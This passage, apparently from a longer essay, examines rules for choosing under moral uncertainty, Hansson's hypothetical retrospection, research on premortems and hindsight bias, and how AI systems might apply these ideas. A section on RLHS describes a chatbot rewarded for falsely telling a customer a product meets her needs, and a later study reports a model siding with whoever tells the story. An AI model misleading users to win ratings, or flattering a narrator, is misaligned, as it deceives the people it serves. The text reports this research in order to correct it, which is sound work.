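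MEHR's recommendation reverses when the same numbers describe uncertainty about outcomes. Suppose there is only one theory, and the screening is worth 10 if a new drug works and 0 if it does not, while the nurse is worth 0 if the drug works and 10 if it does not. The clinic is worth 9 either way. The clinic then has the highest expected utility and faces no attacks, so MEHR selects it. The recommendations differ because MEHR averages over outcomes within a theory but not across theories. A programmer who thinks values on different theories have no common scale may accept this difference, but she gives up a compromise that is almost ideal on both theories.

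MEHR can even favour a gamble that might achieve nothing over a reliable compromise. Suppose the clinic were experimental, with a 60% chance of being worth 15 on both theories and a 40% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value would still be 9. It would draw objections under both theories if it failed, but under neither if it succeeded, because 15 is more than any other project offers. It would therefore score 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and beat the other projects, which score 1.

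Adding an option can also change which of the others she may choose. If only the screening and the clinic are available, each scores 1 and she may fund either. Once somebody suggests the nurse, the clinic scores 2 and she may no longer fund it. This violates *expansion consistency*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for the principle that if two options are both permissible, adding a third must leave them both permissible or make them both impermissible.

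Hansson himself judges an option against its alternatives, so he could accept that a new alternative sometimes makes an old choice indefensible. Leaving a building unprotected is much harder to defend once a cheap alarm is on the market. But adding the nurse as an option gives the official a weaker reason to object to the clinic than to the screening. On theory 2, the clinic is worse than the nurse by 1 and the screening is worse by 10, yet only the clinic's score rises.

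Hansson's fallback rule would favour the clinic if it also covered moral uncertainty. Suppose the official looks back on her choice from each theory and measures the violation f by how far the choice falls short of the best project. The highest value of f is 10 for the screening and for the nurse but only 1 for the clinic, so she funds the clinic. MEHR only counts objections, so it rejects the clinic. But Hansson's rule requires comparing how serious shortfalls are across theories, which MEHR was designed to avoid.

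### Can anyone compare values across theories?

Expected choiceworthiness depends on such comparisons, and a moral theory does not come with a conversion rate. Suppose the official multiplies all the values on theory 1 by k. This leaves its ranking and the relative sizes of its differences unchanged, but expected choiceworthiness becomes:

Screening: 5k
Clinic: 4.5k + 4.5
Nurse: 5

The screening wins if k is above 9, the nurse wins if k is below 1/9, and the clinic wins for every value in between. The official therefore needs only a rough idea of how the theories compare, as long as a good compromise is available. Without the clinic, the choice between the other two depends on whether k is above or below 1.

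One way philosophers have tried to fix the scale is to use a value that both theories share as a common unit. For example, an agent who is sure that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty matters too can treat a unit of welfare as equally important either way. This works less well for utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, because breaking Kant's categorical imperative has no numerical value. Makins gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which don't specify how many points a person loses by coveting or gains by keeping the Sabbath.

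MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that all moral theories may refer to a universal scale of choiceworthiness. Van de Poel objects that even if such a scale exists, knowing this would not help anyone decide which numbers to enter.

Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling each theory's values so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same on every theory. In the health official's case, the gaps are already equal. But suppose someone adds a project D that nobody would choose, worth −90 on theory 1 and 5 on theory 2. The gap on theory 1 is now 100, so every difference on that theory shrinks to a tenth of its former size relative to theory 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clinic averages (0.99 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.945 and the nurse averages (0.9 + 1) / 2 = 0.95, so adding D leads the official to fund the nurse instead. MEHR is therefore not the only method whose results depend on which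 other options are available.

A later proposal gives each theory's values the same *variance* (a measure of how spread out they are) over all possible options. This keeps the scale the same in every choice, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each of infinitely many possible options.

Makins suggests that the agent ask how much she would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Her answers are all on one scale because they all describe her own desires, and she can have desires about following the Ten Commandments even though the commandments contain no numbers. Makins offers this as an account of what is rational for her to do. Someone who would hardly care if theory 2 turned out to be true could therefore give it little weight, which may be rational but does little to protect the people in the homeless shelter.

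MEHR does not require comparing values across moral theories, which is its clearest advantage over expected choiceworthiness. My Favourite Theory and the Borda count do not require this either, but unlike MEHR, they do not specify how to treat a 2% chance of breaking a ban.

### Enormous stakes and small credences

If the agent can compare values across theories, she faces the opposite problem, which is that a very demanding theory may decide everything. In another of Makins's examples, a lottery winner is unsure whether to give money to a malaria charity or to her family. On an impartial theory, the charity is worth 1,000 and her family 10. On a theory of special obligations, the charity is worth 40 and her family 60. She has 40% credence in the impartial theory and 60% in the other:

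Charity: 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424
Family: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40

She gives the money to charity, although she thinks that is probably the wrong choice. Many people would accept this result, but it is harder to accept when the credence is tiny. Suppose the health official has 0.1% credence in a third theory on which failing to help the homeless is a catastrophe worth −100,000. This subtracts about 100 from the scores of the screening and the clinic, so she funds the nurse because of a theory she is almost sure is false.

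She could ignore theories in which she has less than about 1% credence. Any threshold would be arbitrary, though, and she might divide a respectable theory into 200 slightly different versions that each fall below it. She could also limit how much can be at stake. But if the theory is about saving lives, it is hard to explain why the next life should count for less because many others are already at risk.

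Enormous values can't dominate MEHR's choice, because it counts a catastrophe as one objection, just like a trivial shortfall. But in this example it would still choose the nurse option, which scores 1 when the third theory has equal rank, compared with 2 for the screening and 3 for the clinic. A theory with 0.1% credence has as much influence as one with 50%, because MEHR doesn't use credences.

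The programmer could give the third theory a lower rank. That theory would then make no difference here, even if the official's credence in it were 30%, because theory 1 favours the other two projects over the nurse and blocks any objection from a lower-ranked theory. Ranking one theory below another always gives the higher one priority, so it can't express that the lower one is only somewhat less likely to be true.

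### How many theories are there?

Methods that count theories also need a way to decide what makes up a single theory. In the insulin experiment, the Manchester group treated Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare as separate theories, though a utilitarian would consider them parts of the same one. Separating them ensures that neither person is forgotten, but doing the same with more people can produce strange results.

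Suppose a hospital robot can either save one patient's life or relieve ten other patients' mild headaches. With a single utilitarian theory, it saves the life. With a separate theory for each patient's welfare, saving the life is worse according to ten theories and relieving the headaches is worse according to only one, so the robot relieves the headaches. Dividing utilitarianism this way leaves out how much each patient stands to gain or lose, which is what a utilitarian would want the robot to consider.

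My Favourite Theory has the reverse problem, because dividing a theory weakens it. In a case van de Poel describes, someone has 20% credence in utilitarianism and 80% in deontology, but divides deontology into ten versions with 8% each. Utilitarianism then becomes her favourite theory, although all the deontological versions agree that she should do something else. Under expected choiceworthiness, dividing a theory into versions that agree makes no difference, because their credences add up to the original theory's.

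The same idea would fix the counting problem in MEHR. The programmer could weight each theory's objections by a credence, so that ten copies of a theory had no more influence than one. The screening and the nurse would then score 0.5 and the clinic 1, so the machine would still reject the compromise. To accept it, she would also have to weight each objection by how far the option falls short. The scores would then be:

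Screening: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5
Clinic: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1
Nurse: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The clinic now has the lowest score and wins. But the option with the lowest expected shortfall always has the highest expected choiceworthiness, so with these two repairs she would be using the same rule she was trying to avoid, and she would still need a common scale.

### Machines that combine several theories

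In 2021, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman built one of the first learning systems for acting under moral uncertainty. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* describes a method in which each moral theory has a credence and a limited budget of votes, and the system learns how to spend those votes at each step. The budget stops a theory from dominating the decision just because its numbers are large. Kolker and colleagues note that the method has difficulty comparing a utilitarian theory, which scores actions, with a deontological one, which usually permits or forbids them. MEHR handles that combination more easily, but Ecoffet and Lehman's system can represent different degrees of belief in the theories.

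In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) let credences in moral theories vary with the situation and even with the action. In their example, a small firefighting robot reaches two burning rooms in a hospital in a blockaded country and can deal with only one fire. The left room holds scarce insulin that could save dozens of diabetics if the blockade lasts. The right room holds an unconscious patient. The robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rule that it must help anyone in immediate danger. It has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil reduce its credence in utilitarianism to 20% when it evaluates the left room and leave it at 60% for the right room.

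They give the left room a value of 1 on utilitarianism and 0 on the rule, and the right room 0 and 3. Expected choiceworthiness is then 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the left room and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient. It would also do so without the adjustment, because the left room would score 0.6, still below 1.2. The adjustment would change the choice if saving the patient were worth 1 on the rule instead of 3. The right room would then score 0.4, above the left room's adjusted score of 0.2 but below its unadjusted score of 0.6.

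Szabo and Modgil prove that their method can choose an action that is worse than another on every theory. Suppose action a is worth 1 on one theory and 9 on a second, while action b is worth 2 and 10. If the context puts 90% of the credence for a on the second theory and 90% of the credence for b on the first, a scores 8.2 and b scores 2.8, so the method chooses a. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that this result may not be a fault.

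It would be a serious fault in hypothetical retrospection if an agent could follow it, look back on choosing a, and find that she had known b was better on every theory she took seriously. The problem seems to come from treating a poor forecast as a reason to doubt utilitarianism. A robot with a slow processor has less reason to trust its estimate of how many diabetics the insulin will save, but no less reason to think that consequences matter. It could lower the estimate without changing its credence in any moral theory.

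Other recent systems score or merge several moral perspectives. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) describes one by Dubey and colleagues that rates each possible action from five perspectives, adds up the ratings and, among the actions that do the task, picks the one with the highest total. Another, by Dognin and colleagues, writes a short recommendation from each perspective and merges them using weights learned from similar cases.

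Yaacov objects that careful thought about a hard case often changes a person's understanding of it, so the old weights no longer apply. He imagines an elderly man with severe cognitive impairment who fights off essential treatment and endangers the people around him. A program that chose between sedating him and respecting his refusal might miss a better response, such as combining minimal sedation with gentle guidance and continued reassurance. Yaacov wants a machine to work out such responses by arguing from several moral perspectives. His objection is a good one against all the rules above, because none of them can choose an option that nobody has listed. But he presents only a design, and a machine that reasoned this way would still need a way to settle any remaining conflicts.

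### One lockdown, several answers

Van de Poel shows how much the choice of rule can matter. He imagines a government in the COVID-19 pandemic that is choosing between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full one. It is unsure about three theories, and he makes up these values:

| Option | Utilitarianism (credence 0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarianism (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
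| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

Expected choiceworthiness and My Favourite Theory both favour a full lockdown. The Borda count and a pairwise version of My Favourite Option favour a partial one. Maximin favours no lockdown, because that option's lowest value is 10, compared with 5 and 0 for the others. That result depends entirely on libertarianism, the theory in which the government has least credence. He doesn't test MEHR, but on his numbers, with the theories ranked equally, all three options tie if each theory counts once, and a partial lockdown wins if every attacker counts.

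The results depend on the numbers as well as the rule. If having no lockdown were worth 90 on the libertarian theory instead of 60, its expected choiceworthiness would be 32 and it would beat the full lockdown.

A government might then wonder which rule to trust, and need a further rule to decide that, and so on. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports more hopeful answers. Andrew Sepielli argues that it can be better to account for more of one's uncertainty even if one can never account for all of it. Philip Trammell shows that, under fairly strong assumptions, the different rules agree at some level of the regress.

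Van de Poel himself objects that expected choiceworthiness leaves a government unable to justify its decision. People who have lost their businesses want reasons, and telling them that a full lockdown scored 31 doesn't give them any. He considers the reply that a procedure can justify its result, as an election does, but answers that voters have accepted elections as a procedure but not this calculation.

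The objection is strong when a theory with a tiny credence determines the choice because its stakes are enormous. It is weaker when the option with the best average is a compromise. The health official can explain that the clinic does nearly as much for the city's health as the screening and nearly as much for its poorest residents as the nurse. Anyone can understand these moral reasons without seeing the calculation.

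Van de Poel prefers to treat moral theories as sources of complementary reasons, rather than as rivals of which only one can be true. He wants decision-makers to consider moral uncertainty from the start, when this may lead them to new options, such as a lockdown that the government can easily reverse. He proposes hypothetical retrospection as one way to do this. The government would imagine each possible outcome, judge it by several moral theories and try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable under any credible one.

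This extends Hansson's procedure to moral uncertainty without MEHR's counting method. Which options pass depends on what "unacceptable" means. All three of the health official's projects fail if anything short of the best is unacceptable, but if only serious shortfalls are, the clinic alone passes. Van de Poel recognises that sometimes no option will pass and suggests looking for the least unacceptable one, which brings back the problem of comparing theories. He says he has not worked out a complete alternative.

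### Choosing a rule to fit the disagreement

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord choose a method according to what the theories allow people to compare, rather than expecting one formula to work everywhere. The examples above support that approach.

Expected choiceworthiness works best when the theories share a unit. A hospital may be sure that it should reduce suffering and unsure only whether a severely ill patient's pain should count two or three times as much as a healthier patient's. It can average over the two weights without the difficulties of comparing utilitarianism with Kantian ethics. When the theories provide only rankings, the Borda count uses all the information in them, though adding similar options can change the result.

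Voting and bargaining are better suited to disagreements between people than to one person's uncertainty, which involves no separate parties to satisfy. If half a town's residents care most about total health and half about the poorest, the council has to treat both groups fairly, and it may matter that both agreed to the clinic. Szabo and Modgil treat credences as a stand-in for the share of people who support each theory, and the Manchester group leaves the choice of theories to the owners, regulators and other people a machine affects. Both are therefore dealing partly with a political problem. MEHR has a drawback here because it gives a theory held by one regulator the same weight as one held by thousands of patients, unless someone ranks the theories.

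My Favourite Theory is reasonable for someone who is nearly certain of one theory and sees little at stake under the others. It also suits an official who has to give a clear public reason and apply it consistently for years.

MEHR is most useful when at least one theory is a ban, outcomes are uncertain, and nobody can say how much breaking the ban is worth. It can account for how likely each option is to break the ban, which the Borda count can do only if the programmer first ranks the options separately for each theory. But MEHR may reject an option that comes close to satisfying every theory. If the list includes such an option, the programmer would do better to compare how far each option falls short, even if the comparison is rough.

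## Does imagining hindsight lead to better moral judgements?

A factory owner who imagines a fire learns nothing about fires. He still thinks there is a 2% chance of one and cares about the same things. Hansson himself asks why an agent who has to use her present information and values anyway should imagine going forwards and backwards in time instead of just comparing the options.

He gives a psychological answer. He says that an agent who imagines that something has already happened thinks about it more seriously and in more detail, which can change her conclusion. He compares this to considering a decision from the perspective of other people it affects. A man planning a garden wall may realise, by imagining himself in his neighbour's kitchen, that the wall would block her light, even if he learns no new facts.

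The claim that imagining hindsight improves moral judgements is about how people think, but Hansson had no data from anyone who had used his procedure. He relied partly on experience in risk management. He says that after an accident, people mostly agree about which precautions were missing but argue about who should have taken them. He thought that imagining an accident beforehand might produce some of that agreement early enough to prevent the accident.

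### Explaining a failure in advance

The nearest experiments are about *prospective hindsight*, which means imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining why. Collins summarises this research in *The premortem* and calls it thin. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were good. In 2007, the psychologist Gary Klein described the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons *correctly*, but Collins points out that the experiment didn't measure this.

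In the same study, whether the event was certain mattered more than whether it was in the past or the future. Someone who assumes that a building will burn down next March may therefore think of as many reasons as someone who imagines looking back from April. Hansson's agent also assumes that the fire happens, so she should get the benefit, but looking back may add little.

Klein is known for the *premortem*, a planning exercise based on this idea. A leader tells the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down possible reasons alone, the members take turns reading them out, and the manager uses the list to improve the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member of a team developing software for planning air campaigns said that it would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help but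 had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise seems to have worked here by making it acceptable to speak up, which would not help an owner deciding alone.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking 178 university students, in five conditions, to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. When the students then suggested improvements, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group.

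Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared imagined failure with imagined success. They gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach, in which everyone had five days to change their password. The students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after imagining that the plan had failed, imagining that it had succeeded, or doing an unrelated task. Confidence fell among those who imagined failure, the only group that differed from the one given the unrelated task. This result suggests that when Hansson's agent looks back from both good and bad outcomes, the bad ones have most of the effect.

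Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident. Neither experiment checked this by carrying out the plans. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closer to measuring quality in 2016, according to Collins. They asked 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, to find the risks in fitting a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results. Teams that used a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that used ordinary brainstorming, and were better at finding the unlikely but serious problems that people had missed in the real project.

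That would be useful in hypothetical retrospection, because the agent can't look back from a fire she never thought of. But people who find a problem may not act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams (68 people) that each spent a year making a game. In their premortems, the teams thought of an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams simplified their designs.

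None of these experiments involved a moral question. A premortem might help the factory owner remember that the emergency exit is sometimes locked, but he would still need a way to weigh a small chance of deaths in one building against crushed hands in another.

### Judging after a real outcome

Research on real hindsight is less encouraging. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call *hindsight bias*. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports some of the first experiments on this. Fischhoff gave people short accounts of events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had ended. Different groups heard different endings, so some were false. Whichever ending people heard, they judged it more likely than did people who heard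 none. Those who heard an ending were mostly unaware of this effect, and they overestimated how much they would have known without being told.

Memory is unreliable in the same way. Bernstein et al. (2016) describe a study in which Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trip to China in 1972. Afterwards, people who had thought he was unlikely to meet Mao remembered having thought it likely. Fischhoff and Beyth conclude that people are generally unable to tell how much knowing the outcome has changed their judgement.

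Hansson tells the agent to judge only by what she knew when she chose. An experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, described in the online essay *Hindsight bias*, gives some idea of how well people can do this. One group had to decide whether a city should take precautions against a flood, and 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify them. A second group was told that a flood had happened, and that the city was negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood had been above 10%. In this group, 57% found the city negligent. A third group was also specifically told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% found the city negligent.

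Hindsight bias weakens Hansson's evidence from risk management. People may agree after an accident because they can now see what was wrong, or because they all overestimate how obvious it was beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, say that the bias makes people focus on one explanation of what happened, neglect other reasonable ones, and become too sure of their judgements in general.

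*Hindsight bias* adds that people looking back greatly underestimate what effective precautions would have cost. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal lost its flexibility in the cold. Engineers had seen warning signs about the seals, but large projects produce many warnings, and most come to nothing.

The factory owner could make this mistake with imaginary accidents too. Suppose he can think of 20 unlikely accidents, each of which would cost 60,000 euros to prevent. Whichever accident he looks back from, 60,000 euros will seem a small price. But preventing all of them would cost 1.2 million, and he has only 900,000 to spend on safety. He can avoid the mistake by remembering the other 19 each time, which Hansson's procedure allows.

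### Do imagined outcomes distort judgement too?

The owner has one clear advantage over the people who judged the city, because no fire has happened and he has no knowledge of the outcome to ignore. He can write down his 2% estimate before he starts imagining and look at it again afterwards.

The owner may find that he no longer believes his 2% estimate. The students who did a premortem became less confident in a plan without learning anything new about it, so imagining an outcome can evidently change how likely people think it is. If the owner's estimate rises to 10%, he should ask whether he has remembered something relevant, like the fire inspector's letter, or has only pictured the smoke more clearly.

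Hansson wants the imagined future to be concrete, but this may distort people's judgement. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, which is about training health professionals, reports that simple, coherent explanations of an event increase hindsight bias, as do video replays. Imagining a fire concretely may make the owner take it seriously but also overestimate how likely it is.

Outcomes also affect moral judgements directly. The students who read about the bypass operation thought less of the physician's reasoning when the patient died. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* explains how hindsight bias could contribute to such effects. If a careless driver hits a child, people may conclude that an accident was quite likely all along, which would make the driver seem less unlucky and more to blame.

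Comparing outcomes side by side seems to help. *Moral luck in investment contexts* summarises experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, who showed some people only one version of a story and others both the lucky and the unlucky versions. People who saw one version judged the agent partly by the outcome, but most who saw both considered the two agents morally equivalent. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, a study of criminal attempts, comparing the versions halved the effect of the outcome on blame, although people still wanted to punish the unlucky agent more.

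Hansson's procedure makes the agent do something similar. The owner considers the alarm both with and without a fire, knowing it is the same decision each time. This should protect him better than the premortem, where the team considers only failure, but it may not work everywhere. *Moral luck in investment contexts* also reports its own study, in which people knowingly judged investments less moral when they lost money.

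The wording of the question probably matters as well. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes a study by Fiery Cushman in which Jenny, welding in a sculpture class, may or may not burn her partner. Whether people thought she had acted wrongly depended on what she wanted and believed, and hardly at all on whether she burned him, but how much they blamed her depended on the burn too. Under Hansson's full procedure, people judge whether the choice was morally acceptable, which is close to judging whether it was wrong. His short version for risk managers, in which they make a decision they could defend after an accident, may encourage them to think about blame instead. A manager worried about blame could overspend on preventing accidents that would reach the newspapers.

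There is also some evidence that putting an event in the past makes people take it *less* seriously. Burns, Caruso and Bartels found that people consider the same misdeed more intentional and more deserving of punishment if it is going to happen than if it has already happened. In one experiment, 472 people imagined playing for money with a stranger who could choose a selfish, a fair or a generous die. The game was in the past in half of the conditions and in the future in the other half. An article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a more recent proposal that people feel more strongly about the future because it is uncertain and they can still influence it.

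If so, an owner who imagines a fire as over may care less about it than one who imagines it as still to come. But the first owner still knows that the fire is in his future and that he can prevent it. Existing experiments don't show whether this knowledge influences him more than imagining the fire as over.

### A program has nothing to imagine

Hansson's answer to the objection doesn't apply to MEHR. The program stores a fire as a few statements and a probability, and it processes the deaths of 20 people the same way as a missed apple. With a single utilitarian theory and one class of utilities, the objection is provably correct, because the program then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

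However, the program easily follows the rule that the people who judged the flood failed to follow. It keeps the probability of fire at 2% even in a branch where the building burns down.

The procedure gives the program a systematic comparison of outcomes and a record of the objections the program found. Hansson expected the procedure to help people notice something they had overlooked, but neither the comparison nor the record does this for the program.

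### Showing raters the consequences

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. It can at least write a detailed description of a possible future, which might lead it to include facts it would otherwise have left out. Developers have already used simulated hindsight to train such models, though for a different purpose.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that people often rate advice before they know whether it was good. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely tells her that one is in stock. She gives the chatbot five stars and learns the truth only when the television arrives. Training on her rating then rewards the chatbot for an answer that pleased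 her but was false.

Their solution is to simulate what happens next and show the rater the result first. In simplified form, let U(s) be how good things are for the customer if the true situation is s. The two methods then estimate:

Immediate rating: average of U(s), using the customer's beliefs about s
Hindsight rating: average of U(s), using the simulator's beliefs about s

The chatbot can raise the first average by misleading the customer, but not the second, because the simulator doesn't rely on what the chatbot told her.

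Liang and colleagues trained small open models to give advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model played the customers and provided the ratings used in training. The team then tested two versions of a shopping assistant on 200 people in 10 scenarios. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought had learned whether the product met their requirements. In the table, benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

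| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally happy with both assistants. Those who had used the first one became much less happy when they learned what they had bought.

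This is good evidence for using hindsight to train a shopping assistant, but the rater judges the advice by what she knows now, which Hansson forbids. In his method, an agent judges her decision by what she knew when she made it. Regret in this experiment meant returning the product, so it could include regret about bad luck.

In most of the shopping cases, the two questions have the same answer. The chatbot had access to the specifications when it gave its advice and the customer did not, so when she learns that the television is not 8K, she can fairly hold it against the advice. Baron and Hershey made the same point about people who judge a decision without the decision-maker's information.

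The answers differ when the chatbot is uncertain too. Suppose a television's specifications don't mention resolution, but 90% of similar televisions have 8K. The chatbot tells the customer exactly this, and the customer buys the television, which turns out not to have 8K. The advice was fine by Hansson's standard, but a rater who sees the outcome may still mark it down.

Over thousands of sales, this matters less. If the chatbot always recommends the cheapest suitable television, its advice earns 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, an average of 0.8, so training still favours it over telling customers to buy nothing. Judging one decision by its outcome is a mistake, but the average over many outcomes estimates expected value, so the method also has the limits of expected value. If the chatbot falsely tells a customer that a sale ends tonight and she is happy with what she buys, her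 rating won't reflect the lie.

### Could a language model look back reliably?

A model carrying out Hansson's procedure would have to think of relevant futures, keep its information and values fixed, and weigh the resulting arguments. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests how well models reason about moral problems, rather than which answer they choose. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy helped write its 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as one in which an AI system could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The largest group of criteria, about 39%, concerns whether the model identifies the relevant considerations.

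This kind of scoring would suit hypothetical retrospection, which also allows people to defend different conclusions. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 cases, the two sets scored about equally, at 0.53 and 0.55. *MOREBENCH* does not test whether imagining later outcomes improves a model's reasoning, but it does show that models' results in mathematics, coding and science are a poor guide to how well they reason about morality.

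Much of the scoring uses the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For some commercial models, this is only a summary that another process generated. A hospital that asked such a model to look back on a decision might therefore get convincing reasons without knowing whether they affected the choice.

Better arguments don't necessarily lead to better judgements either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model from Google's Gemma family on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from the perspective of a moral theory, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the better ones. Its assessments of arguments agreed fairly well with people's.

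Training made the model more decisive. On difficult dilemmas, reversing the order of the two options changed its answer in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. In a test that described everyday conflicts from each side in turn, it agreed with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, only slightly down from 45.3%. It also became slightly more likely to accept a misleading description of the problem.

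These are serious weaknesses for hypothetical retrospection. The factory owner has to imagine facing the families from the temporary building in one future and the workers with crushed hands in another, and apply the same values each time. A model that sides with whoever is speaking would condemn him in both. A prompt that begins "ten people have died in the fire" also frames the problem, and the model might condemn the decision because of that framing alone.

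The model in this experiment was small, and larger ones may do better. A version with about 31 billion parameters judged pairs of arguments much more consistently, leaving 10.7% undecided, compared with 33.5% for the small model. When the two did decide, they agreed with people about equally often (80.4% and 78.5%). Showing the small model four carefully chosen examples reduced its tendency to side with the narrator, to 26.8%, but it then accepted misleading descriptions in 29.0% of cases, up from 5.2%.

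No one seems to have published an experiment comparing the choices a language model makes when it carries out Hansson's procedure with those it makes otherwise. No one seems to have made this comparison with people either.

In one simple part of such an experiment, researchers could ask a model to rate the physician's decision about the bypass operation while imagining that the patient lives or that he dies. If its rating changed as the students' ratings did, it would be failing to keep its information fixed. The researchers could then test whether the model finds facts hidden in a long description, such as the inspector's letter, more often when it looks back than when it is told to list everything that could go wrong. People could take the same test, and a third group could do a premortem. To find out whether the choices were better, they would also need cases where people with different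 moral views agree on the answer. In some of these, the right choice should be to accept the risk, because otherwise a method that only made everyone more cautious would appear to work.
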